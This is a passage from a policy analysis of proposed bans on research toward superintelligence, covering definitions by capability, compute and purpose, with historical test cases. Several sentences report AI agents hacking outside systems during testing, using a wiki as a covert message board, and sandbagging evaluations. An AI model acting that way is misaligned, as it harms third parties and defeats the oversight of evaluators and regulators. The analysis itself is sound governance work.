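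Models of late 2026 have at least some of these traits. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, describes how 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has also admitted that its agents used a German wiki as a covert message board. Some of the traits cover much milder behaviour if a court reads them literally. A chatbot that bluffs at poker deceives a human, and an agent that edits its own settings file arguably modifies its functions.

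Schlangen objects that the bill would therefore outlaw AI that leading laboratories build today. His best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which described current models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". He also objects that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, a serious concern because a model can have abilities that the people who trained it did not expect.

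The sponsors have a partial answer. Under their summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as unauthorised cyberattacks, so a developer could perhaps keep a model after removing the trait. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs. Neither point deals with the first trait, the ability to speed up AI research. A model that is good at programming and mathematics will have that ability whether or not its makers want it to, and it is hard to see how they could remove it and keep the rest.

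### How the Act would affect research

The precursor list covers a very broad range of systems but few methods. The phrase "could lead to" links a trait to superintelligence, not an experiment to a system. Someone who invents a training method on a small network has not developed a system that displays a listed trait, though someone who later uses the method in a large model might have.

The word "possess" is too broad. It covers a university that downloads an open model with one of the traits, even if its researchers want to find out how to remove the trait.

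The Act's temporary pause would affect more research directly. Stan reports that it covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times MIRI's limit for prohibited training. DeepSeek's R1 started from a base model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training that base model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula *C* = 6*ND*. This is below the pause's threshold, so DeepSeek could have developed R1 and published the recipe during it.

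After the pause, a company would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that the company would also have to submit plans to the department before starting development. A regulator could ask about new methods at that point, but only for projects large enough to need a plan.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the United States needed an AI agency, opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far, though he can see a case for a pause of even several years. Mistakes in the definition are also more serious in a permanent ban, because its meaning of "most domains" must still make sense when AI systems look quite different. A pause can expire before anyone has to settle what the phrase means.

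A British bill from the same month has a similar aim. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. The bill aims to prevent the development of "artificial superintelligence systems" in the UK and beyond. Private member's bills like this one rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. Like the American bill, it would need a further rule to decide which earlier experiments count as developing a superintelligent system.

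### What a test can prove

Any list of forbidden abilities depends on tests, which are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a practice network can break into similar networks, even if it fails on later attempts. If it never succeeds, it may lack the ability, or it may have been given a badly worded prompt, too little time or no access to a tool it needed.

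A small change to a prompt can greatly improve a model's performance. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's models a set of arithmetic word problems and raised its score from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent, without retraining it, by adding the words "Let's think step by step". An inspector who had certified a week earlier that the model could not do such problems would have been wrong and would have had no way of knowing.

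Testing also cannot easily rule out rare successes. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts at a task, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 failures, the rate could still be 1 per cent. At that rate, someone who ran the model a thousand times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Models can also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and some can tell when they are being tested. Under SB 53, a California law, large developers report on the risks of using their own models internally. A second piece from LawAI recommends that these reports include any evidence of sandbagging and any difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in more realistic use. Such a difference would show that a clean test result could not be trusted, but it would not show how capable the model was.

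Inspectors have some remedies. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models in 2024 to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that training on a few good demonstrations often brought it back. Inspectors may not have such demonstrations for tasks that no human can do. They can also test for easier skills that the dangerous ability depends on. A model that loses track of a ten-step plan is not close to being able to overthrow a government, so inspectors can pass a weak model with some confidence, but they will be least certain about models near the prohibited threshold.

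Realistic tests are themselves dangerous. LawAI reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during testing. It also reports Google's disclosure that Gemini hacked three companies while being tested.

The treaty would have to specify whether developers must prove that a model lacks a prohibited ability or inspectors must prove that it has one. Probably nobody could lawfully train a very capable model under the first rule, while some dangerous models would pass under the second. Neither rule would help much with a new method, because there is nothing to test until someone trains a model with it.

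### Bans on recursive self-improvement

A narrower proposal is to ban recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. This avoids many of these tests because the definition depends on who does the research. In November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI", and he later told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win some Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Schlangen notes that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears once in that act, without a definition.

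The scope of a ban depends heavily on its definitions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, released on 30 November 2026, uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI and reserves "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for full automation, where no human intervention is needed. A ban on RSI in this strict sense would prohibit nothing that laboratories now do, because people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A company could comply by keeping one person to approve the plans. The Act's wording, "automate or greatly accelerate", is too broad and could cover an ordinary programming assistant.

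A limit between the two needs a number, most obviously the share of research that AI performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* explains that this figure counts work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, and that it was 1 per cent five months earlier.

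A limit of 10 per cent would have forced Anthropic to return work to people, and one of 50 per cent would have let Claude's share almost double. Between the two dates, the ratio of AI-led to other work grew about 35-fold, doubling roughly once a month. At that pace, the share would have passed 50 per cent in October 2026 and 90 per cent around the start of 2027. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, but they suggest that negotiators could easily agree on a limit that would be out of date before governments ratified it.

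AI's share of the work is also easy to manipulate. A laboratory could lower it without reducing Claude's contribution by hiring more people, or by having someone check Claude's work often enough that the supervision no longer counted as high-level. The share also depends on the unit of measurement. If AI did ninety routine tasks in a project and people did the ten that set its direction, AI's share would be 90 per cent if measured by tasks and zero if measured by decisions about direction. Anthropic based its estimate on its own models' ratings, which is reasonable for a company tracking a trend but would not satisfy a rival government.

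The share of computing power that goes to AI-assisted or AI-directed research is easier to check. LawAI suggests that developers report this share to California, covering the compute they use for experiments, training and running models. Inspectors could compare the reported figure with records from the chips, though they would need some way to distinguish an agent doing AI research from one writing software for a customer.

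Drafters could instead limit how much automation speeds up progress. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took people as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). This estimate excludes any help AI gives with work that people still lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic and found a larger effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably explained most of the acceleration.

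Anthropic's safety policy already contains a threshold of this type. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than more chips. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of the company, thinks Anthropic already has. METR had deep access to the company, but its estimates still range from well below to well above a factor of two, and a treaty inspector's estimates would probably be no more precise.

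*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This rule would not depend on a share or a speed. An inspector could check when a company finished a model and when its research staff first used it. If a company produced a new generation every 180 days, adding the full wait would lengthen each cycle to 240 to 270 days. The real delay would be shorter because the older model could keep doing research in the meantime. The treaty would need to define "much stronger", and a company could avoid the wait by training a series of slightly stronger models.

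An international version of such a ban would also disadvantage some countries more than others. Amodei's September essay proposed a US–China deal with a speed limit on RSI, alongside continued American restrictions on chip exports. LawAI argues that China would not accept both. Better algorithms are China's best chance of making up for having fewer chips, and a partial ban on AI-assisted research would take that chance away. LawAI proposes giving China equal access to the world's chips in return. That makes sense as a bargain, but it would give Chinese developers more computing power, which they could use to run existing methods at larger scale. An agreement that capped training in both countries could offer parity without that side effect.

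A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would not stop algorithmic progress. People could still invent new methods without AI's help, and a training compute threshold would become less effective at the pace of their progress.

### The four test cases

The table applies the Act's list of precursors to the first system that resulted from each advance, as if the Act had been in force at the time.

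| Test case | What the first system could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Translate from English into German and French | Permitted |
| FlashAttention | The same as existing models, after faster training | Permitted |
| Chinchilla scaling law | Answer 67.5 per cent of questions in a broad set of exams, against an estimated 90 per cent for human experts | Permitted |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, by OpenAI's assessment of o1-preview | Arguably prohibited |

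A ban on recursive self-improvement would have permitted all four, because people did the research. A ban on research that "could lead to" superintelligence might have covered all of them, but few officials in 2017 would have thought to apply it to a translation program.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the only case where the list might have worked, and even then it could only have stopped OpenAI from using or releasing a model it had already trained.

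## Definitions by the computing power an experiment uses

A treaty could control or prohibit research whose experiments use more than a set amount of compute. Researchers can estimate how many FLOP a planned training run will need from the formula *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. They would therefore know in advance whether the rule covered an experiment, whereas nobody can test an AI system's capabilities until it has been trained. Inspectors could check chips instead of judging researchers' motives. The main doubt is whether the amount of compute an experiment uses has much to do with how dangerous its result is.

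### What to count

The limit could apply to a single run, a whole project, everything an organisation does in a given period, or the hardware it owns. The choice matters for projects with many runs, such as the Chinchilla study, for which DeepMind trained more than 400 models. Barnett estimates that the experiments took 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP in total.

- **Per run.** The average run in the study took about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP. MIRI's draft requires approval only above 10^22, so most of the runs would probably have needed none, even though the study as a whole used ten times that amount. The wording leaves some doubt, because Scher and colleagues include "large-scale hyperparameter searches" in their definition of a training run. Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the size of the model. A lawyer could argue that 400 models of different sizes were one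 search and therefore one run.
- **Per project.** The study would exceed a limit of 10^22 tenfold. But somebody has to decide where a project begins and ends, and a laboratory could register the same work as eleven projects.
- **Per organisation over a period.** Barnett's example is 10^21 FLOP a month, with a budget that resets at regular intervals or after an audit. DeepMind would have needed almost nine years' allowance. The treaty would also have to define an organisation, since a university with fifty AI groups would otherwise get the same budget as a company with three employees.
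- **By hardware owned.** Barnett suggests 5,000 trillion operations per second as an example, or about five H100s. This limits how fast an organisation can work but not how much it can do. At the speed that MIRI's drafters assume for their own limit, five H100s would get through DeepMind's experiments in about eight months.

### Existing thresholds apply to models

Several laws already contain compute thresholds, but they apply to models, not research. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model that can generate language, images or video is general-purpose. The Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026. Bertuzzi's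 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) predicted that tens of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within months, and reported that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state that models behind the frontier may also become dangerous, and that California may then need another law.

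Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, developers must count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, except compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's example of exempt compute is exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, which would be the main target of a halt. The exemption is reasonable in a law about products, because regulators care about the model on the market rather than the failed ideas that came before it.

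Negotiators could still borrow some of the Commission's counting rules. Under these rules, a developer that generates 100 samples of training data and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. It must also count the compute used to produce any existing parameters it builds into the model, so it cannot reset the total by stopping a run and restarting from the saved parameters.

Other parts of the guidelines would leave gaps if a treaty copied them. Compute used to generate data does not count if the data is publicly accessible, so a laboratory could lower its total by publishing the data. In distillation, the compute used to train the larger model does not count either. The guidelines also allow developers' compute estimates to be wrong by up to 30 per cent, which is tolerable for a reporting duty but would be awkward for a criminal limit.

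The guidelines also show how low MIRI's limit of 10^22 FLOP is. To decide what counts as general-purpose, the Commission looked at eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Training them took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so all eight would need approval under MIRI's draft.

### What past innovations cost

Barnett's July 2025 study is the main evidence on how much research a compute limit would stop. It covers 36 innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the three earlier models on which these two were based. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper, including those trained for comparison. Some figures came from the papers' authors. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips where the paper gave enough detail.

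Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He adds that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it much in rival countries either, since those countries already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

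The table shows how many innovations would have fit under each of four caps on total FLOP, according to Barnett's estimates. The last column covers only the most recent innovations.

| Cap on the project's total FLOP | Allowed, of all 36 | Allowed, of the 8 from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 18 | 0 |
| 10^22 | 24 | 1 |
| 10^23 | 29 | 3 |
| 10^24 | 36 | 8 |

Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of FLOP, so no cap on FLOP would have stopped them. Eight of these nine are more efficient ways of doing a calculation without changing its result, so the researchers did not need to train a whole model to show that it still worked.

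A cap on hardware would have stopped some of the innovations, because the researchers used many chips at once, if only briefly. Of the 23 innovations for which Barnett gives hardware figures, eight used more than 16 H100-equivalents. All eight are ways of fitting or spreading a large model over many chips, and five of them needed negligible FLOP. A hardware cap would therefore restrict research on distributed training better than a FLOP cap, although researchers can develop some of these methods on fewer chips than they used.

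The last column of the table suggests that a cap would stop more research now than it would have in the past. Excluding the negligible cases, Barnett finds that the FLOP used for an innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the hardware used grew by a factor of 2.14. Both rates are well above the 1.3-fold annual improvement in performance per dollar, so researchers were spending more, not just getting cheaper chips. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that needs substantial compute will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow progress, even though they would be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

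This projection is uncertain because it is based on what researchers used when compute was plentiful. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 10^22 FLOP, but most came from companies that had plenty of chips and little reason to use less compute. Under a cap, researchers would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Barnett also expects them to turn to innovations that need less compute to develop and are more useful for smaller systems.

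Other limitations of the study have the opposite effect. Its totals leave out failed experiments, preliminary work, the earlier research each paper built on, and follow-up studies that tested whether a method kept working in larger models. Developing a usable innovation therefore took more computing power than the dataset shows, perhaps much more.

It is unclear which way some biases push the results. The study covers only published work in open models, so it misses any innovations that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept secret. Developers also tend to cite their own colleagues, and five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. The study also leaves out post-training. Barnett suggests that post-training experiments may have needed less compute, because post-training usually took far less compute than pre-training, but this may change as developers use more compute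 for reinforcement learning.

The finding that half the innovations took little computing power to develop is probably sound for the period it covers. A cap low enough to stop that half would be very hard to enforce. Scher calls clusters of eight H100s effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

### What 16 chips can do

MIRI's draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At the drafters' assumed speed, such a cluster performs 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. Dividing the FLOP used in each test case by that speed gives the time the cluster would need to repeat the experiments without inspectors knowing.

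| Test case | FLOP for the experiments | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 42 minutes |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 11 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 1.05 × 10^23 | 77 days |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning (DeepSeek-R1) | roughly 1.6 × 10^23 | about 4 months |

The transformer and FlashAttention experiments would be allowed under almost any limit that governments could enforce. The transformer paper used a single machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. The figure for FlashAttention, if anything, overstates the computing power the research needed. The paper trained whole models to demonstrate the speed-up, but a few short tests would have shown that the output was the same as standard attention's.

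The Chinchilla experiments would exceed a limit of 10^22 FLOP per project. A small cluster could still run them in eleven weeks, if the models fit in its memory.

The last row is an estimate. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and 3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, the model it started from, but both figures are too heavily rounded for their difference to be a reliable estimate of R1's additional training. DeepSeek reported in September 2025 that this training took about 147,000 hours of chip time, about 5.3 per cent of what V3 had needed. Applying that percentage to V3's 3 × 10^24 FLOP gives about 1.6 × 10^23. The true figure may be lower, because reinforcement learning tends to leave chips idle some of the time. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 16 chips would have needed just over a year to do the additional training.

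Whether a limit would have stopped R1 depends on how it treats the base model. Including V3's training, as California would, puts the total above MIRI's absolute limit of 10^24. MIRI's draft also sets a limit of 10^23 for further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, and R1 would probably have exceeded that too. Under the European rules, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, so another firm could have turned V3 into R1 without becoming a provider.

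None of this would have kept the method secret for long after somebody found it. Within days of DeepSeek's publication, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a model with 3 billion parameters, which learned to check its own attempts at a number puzzle. They put the cost at under $30. They already knew that the method worked, and their model posed no threat, but researchers could have kept improving the method at that scale.

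### Ways around a limit

The most obvious way to stay under a limit is to split the work among several groups. Scaling-law research is especially easy to split because it consists of many separate small runs. Nine groups, each with a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month, could have repeated DeepMind's experiments within a year and combined their results. A treaty could add up the compute of groups that coordinate, much as competition law covers companies that coordinate to fix prices. But that rule wouldn't apply to groups that published their results independently, and a tenth group could still combine those results and draw the conclusion.

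Researchers can also use small experiments in place of large ones by extrapolating from runs of up to 10^21 FLOP to 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors might do the same. These forecasts are less reliable for methods whose effectiveness depends on scale.

Theoretical work needs no experiments. A researcher can show on paper that regrouping the multiplications in attention avoids building the large table of weights. A proof that one optimiser converges faster than another uses no FLOP, even if its author hopes that a laboratory will use the result. A compute limit therefore permits all such work by default, including a lot of harmless mathematics and the occasional important idea.

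AI agents make this gap much wider. An agent that reads papers, proposes a new method and writes the code uses inference compute, the computing power needed to run a finished model. MIRI's draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so the agent's reasoning would not count toward the training thresholds. A model like DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP for each token it writes. With 10^22 FLOP it could write about 135 billion tokens of research notes and code, though a cluster of 16 H100s would take much longer than a week because chips generate text less efficiently than they train models.

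The top open models would also fit on an undeclared cluster. MIRI's draft allows such a cluster 1.28 terabytes of chip memory, and Barnett, in his 2026 paper on how governments could lose control of AI development, puts the models' parameters at around 1 terabyte. He warns in the same paper that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone.

It is harder to say how good a model trained below the threshold could become by thinking for longer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a shift toward inference could derail governance based on training thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared benchmark scores for models with different amounts of training and found the danger more limited. On a set of difficult science questions, models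 trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,000. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although the post gives the figure as roughly 25 times. More tokens stopped helping beyond a certain point.

This is somewhat reassuring about new models trained under the agreement. It is less relevant to research agents, because stronger models already exist, many of them with public parameters, and the draft would allow people to keep running them.

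Negotiators could respond by counting inference for research as well as training. Scher suggests software that scans the inputs and outputs of models on monitored chips for signs of restricted research. This scanning would replace a simple measurement of compute with a judgement about content, and users might disguise their work. It would also miss research run on undeclared chips.

Agents would still need to run experiments, and these would count under the definition. How much that would restrict them depends on whether frontier research is limited mainly by compute or by ideas, which Scher notes is not publicly established.

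### Whether ideas must be tested at scale

Supporters of a compute limit respond to most of these gaps by arguing that a new idea is not worth much until somebody has tested it at scale. Scher cites industry practitioners who find that many promising ideas fail in larger models. Scher also cites evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that some important gains depend on scale. On this view, anyone who wants to advance the frontier must run larger experiments, which are easier to detect, so a limit can still catch the adoption of a method even if it missed the discovery.

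The Chinchilla law fits this pattern. DeepMind confirmed the law by training a 70-billion-parameter model, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Barnett's figure for the experiments cannot include this run, which used more than five times as much compute as finding the law and would have taken 16 H100s 14 months. The transformer also fits, since its value for general-purpose AI became clear only in models far larger than those in the original paper.

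MIRI's draft already uses the same idea. Under Article IV, training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist, and inspectors must check the code before training starts.

The reply is much weaker for methods that leave the result of a calculation unchanged. Barnett marks 13 of his 36 innovations, including FlashAttention, as mathematically equivalent to what came before. A developer can be confident, without training a large model, that such a method will not harm one. Testing whether it saves time on a big cluster still requires a big cluster, but only for a few training steps.

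A halt would also reduce the scale of experiment that researchers need. Scher describes researchers who want to advance the frontier and therefore need experiments near frontier size. If no lawful run may exceed 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs to know only whether a method works at about 10^23 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can reach in 73 days. A group with a few hidden clusters could therefore test its ideas at roughly the scale at which it meant to use them.

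Even where the reply holds, it shows only that the limit would cause a delay. While the limit lasts, researchers could publish hundreds of methods that look good in small models, and nobody would know which ones mattered. That uncertainty would keep the threshold effective only until someone with a large data centre left the agreement. At MIRI's assumed speed, 100,000 H100s could test a hundred of those methods, at 10^23 FLOP each, in a little over a day.

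## Definitions by purpose, and the exemptions for narrow applications and safety research

A compute limit treats a protein model and a chatbot alike if they take the same number of FLOP to train. A definition by purpose would instead restrict research that aims at general-purpose AI and leave other research alone, including narrow applications such as drug discovery and self-driving cars. The version in MIRI's report permits and encourages such applications as long as they do not advance general cognitive capabilities. There is also a strong case for exempting research on making AI safer, but Article VIII does not mention it.

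### Proving that a project is narrow

An AI project usually produces both a trained model and a method for training it. The model can be narrow even when the method is general, so an applicant would need separate evidence for each.

To show that a model is narrow, a developer could give inspectors its training data and the form of its output. If a model has seen only protein structures and can produce only the positions of atoms, nobody can prompt it to write a computer virus. This evidence is weaker if the developer started from a general model, as Waymo did when it adapted Google's Gemini into EMMA, an experimental driving model from 2024. The Sanders and Casar proposal would also ban systems that people could easily modify into superintelligent ones, and its summary lists no exemption for applications. A lightly adapted model might therefore be illegal if the original was close to superintelligent.

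The applicant also has to show that the method would not help train general models. Testing it on a large general model would defeat the purpose of the treaty, and small-scale tests can mislead. The applicant could instead argue from how the method works. For example, software that relies on the fixed positions of a car's cameras would do little to improve a language model. That argument would not have helped the British company Wayve, which in 2023 trained a model to predict driving video in much the way that a language model predicts text. A way to train that model with less compute might well have worked for other kinds of data.

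Some of the permitted applications are also very broad, such as "scientific discovery", one of the examples Scher and colleagues give in Article VIII. A system that read papers, formed hypotheses and planned experiments in any science would be close to the general AI they want to prevent, and AI research is itself a science. The exemption would be safer if it named specific problems, such as predicting how a drug binds to a protein, rather than whole fields.

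The drafters seem to have expected hard cases, since Article IX suggests placing auditors in projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. Scher adds that researchers could register their plans in advance and submit papers for review before publication. Several employees from different divisions could also sign statements that no restricted research was taking place. These checks might expose a team that lied about its purpose, because research tends to leave notes and experiment logs. They would not help with a team that sincerely set out to improve translation and invented a method with general uses.

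### How the transformer became general

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) trained its main models only on sentence pairs, 4.5 million English-German and 36 million English-French. The larger model scored 28.4 on a standard measure of English-to-German translation, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier system. These models could only translate, so a purpose rule would have exempted them.

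But the team also trained a transformer to work out the grammatical structure of English sentences, and the paper mentioned plans to try images, audio and video. Four days after posting it, seven of its eight authors posted another paper, "One Model To Learn Them All", about a single network that learned translation, speech recognition, image recognition and other tasks. An official who read both papers would have had good reason to doubt that translation was the only purpose. But if the exemption had depended on that purpose, the team could easily have left out its plans.

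A purpose rule would clearly have applied to OpenAI's work in June 2018 on the transformer now known as GPT-1. OpenAI trained the model to predict the text of about 7,000 unpublished books, then adapted it to 12 tests of language understanding and beat the previous best result on nine. Predicting the text of novels is not an application, and two months earlier OpenAI had published a charter stating its aim of building AGI. The training took only about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in an hour and a half, so officials would have had to find the project through its staff or publications.

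By then the transformer and code for it had been public for a year. A purpose rule would have come too late to stop the invention, but it could have stopped GPT-1 and the larger models that followed. Supporters of a halt would have valued that highly for as long as every country enforced the rule, but any country that left the agreement could have started from the published method.

### What a strict rule would have cost

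Negotiators could avoid this problem by restricting all research on methods that might turn out to be general, whatever the researchers' purpose. But that could also restrict valuable work on narrow applications such as protein structure prediction.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists used to need months or years of laboratory work to determine one shape. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100 in an international competition to predict them. It relies heavily on attention, which DeepMind adapted to compare related proteins from different species and to keep the predicted distances consistent with one another. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

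AlphaFold 2 is about as narrow as a major AI system can be. DeepMind trained it on 128 processor cores for about 11 days. Even at full speed, those cores would have performed less than 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI's draft would not have required approval for the training run. But a rule that had stopped work on general architectures in 2016 might have prevented or delayed AlphaFold 2. The first AlphaFold, from 2018, was much less accurate, and it too depended on a method from outside biology, a type of network that researchers had developed mainly for recognising images.

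A halt that began now would do less harm, because narrow projects could keep using every method already public. They would lose the benefits of later general research, which nobody can estimate with any confidence.

The other three test cases would fare differently under a purpose rule:

- FlashAttention would be restricted, since it speeds up transformers of every kind. But a team working on proteins could have written much the same code under the exemption. OpenFold, an open-source version of AlphaFold 2, later adopted FlashAttention.
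- The Chinchilla law would be restricted. DeepMind was studying general language models and had no application in mind.
- Reinforcement learning for reasoning might have slipped through at first. DeepSeek introduced the learning algorithm that it later used for R1 in a February 2024 paper about a small model for mathematics, which sounds like a specific application.

### Six tests for a narrow project

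TsviBT has suggested six tests that MIRI's drafters could use to define restricted research. TsviBT called them bad ideas that might prompt better ones, but they are more concrete than anything in the drafts.

One test would require researchers to declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, and would reject broad tasks such as predicting text. This would catch GPT-1 but not the original transformer, which was trained to translate. Developers could easily comply in name only, because many tasks can be described as translation. *Grammar as a Foreign Language* (2014) did this for genuine research purposes, training a translation-style model to turn sentences into written-out parse trees. A company could also declare that it was building an assistant for bank customers, then argue that the assistant needed broad abilities because customers ask about everything.

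Another test would forbid searches through very rich spaces of possible algorithms, and research that makes existing searches much faster. Training a neural network is arguably such a search, since it looks for good parameter values and a large network can represent many different algorithms. On that reading, the test covers all four test cases, as well as a student's first network. If it applies only to programs that write and test other programs, it covers none of the four. A laboratory could disguise that kind of search by having an engineer approve each round, so the records looked like ordinary trial and error.

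A third idea is to have developers show that a system stops working when they remove its domain-specific knowledge. AlphaFold 2 would do well on this test, because its accuracy falls sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related proteins to compare. The transformer would fail it, because its design contains nothing about German or French. But if training data counted as knowledge, nearly every system would pass. A developer could also cheat by designing a general model so that it can't run without first consulting a dictionary it doesn't otherwise need.

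The result can also change as methods improve. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from human games of Go, and in 2016 those games might have looked essential. The next year AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

TsviBT also suggests prohibiting a system if other researchers can copy it into a new domain and it works well there. The transformer would have been prohibited under this test, based on the evidence in its own paper. Vaswani and colleagues changed only a few settings for parsing and trained the model on about 40,000 sentences, yet it beat every previously reported parser except one.

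But the test would also have caught the older networks that the transformer replaced. According to *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, standard parsers had grammar built into their design and were useless for other problems. A recurrent translation-style model with attention matched one of the leading parsers on the same training data, and set a new record with more data. Neural networks move easily between fields, so this test comes close to banning research on them and sending people back to specialised programs that work less well. To pass the test, a developer could tie the code to odd file formats and a fixed vocabulary so that a direct copy would fail, although a good engineer might need only a day to repair the copy.

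Under the fifth test, a red team (people who try to get forbidden behaviour out of a system) would attempt a list of tasks with the system. This test defines research by capability, so it would have allowed the transformer in 2017. A developer could also submit a small or half-trained model and keep the method for later.

Under the last test, researchers must explain why their idea is promising, and only reasons that come from the domain count. This test would have worked surprisingly well in 2017. "Attention Is All You Need" gave three reasons for relying on attention: it can need less computation per layer, it lets more of the work run in parallel, and it shortens the path between distant parts of a text. None of these is specific to translation, the paper's main application. DeepMind's reasons for the design of AlphaFold 2 had much more to do with evolution and geometry.

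This is also the easiest test to fake. The team could have written that German often puts the verb at the end of a clause, so a translator needs good connections between distant words. That is true, and an AI model could produce a similar justification for almost any method. Lying about the purpose would be riskier if inspectors could compare the application with the team's emails and early experiments.

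The tests on copying and on reasons are the most useful, because they could have flagged the transformer before anyone built a general model with it. They would work better for choosing which projects to examine more closely than for approving the projects that pass.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

An exemption for safety research has a similar problem. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. One model learned to predict the answers, and a second learned to do what the first predicted people would like. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

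Reinforcement learning from human feedback was developed as alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Applying the method to the full-sized model took less than 2 per cent of the compute that GPT-3 had needed. ChatGPT followed later that year. Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses the same general approach.

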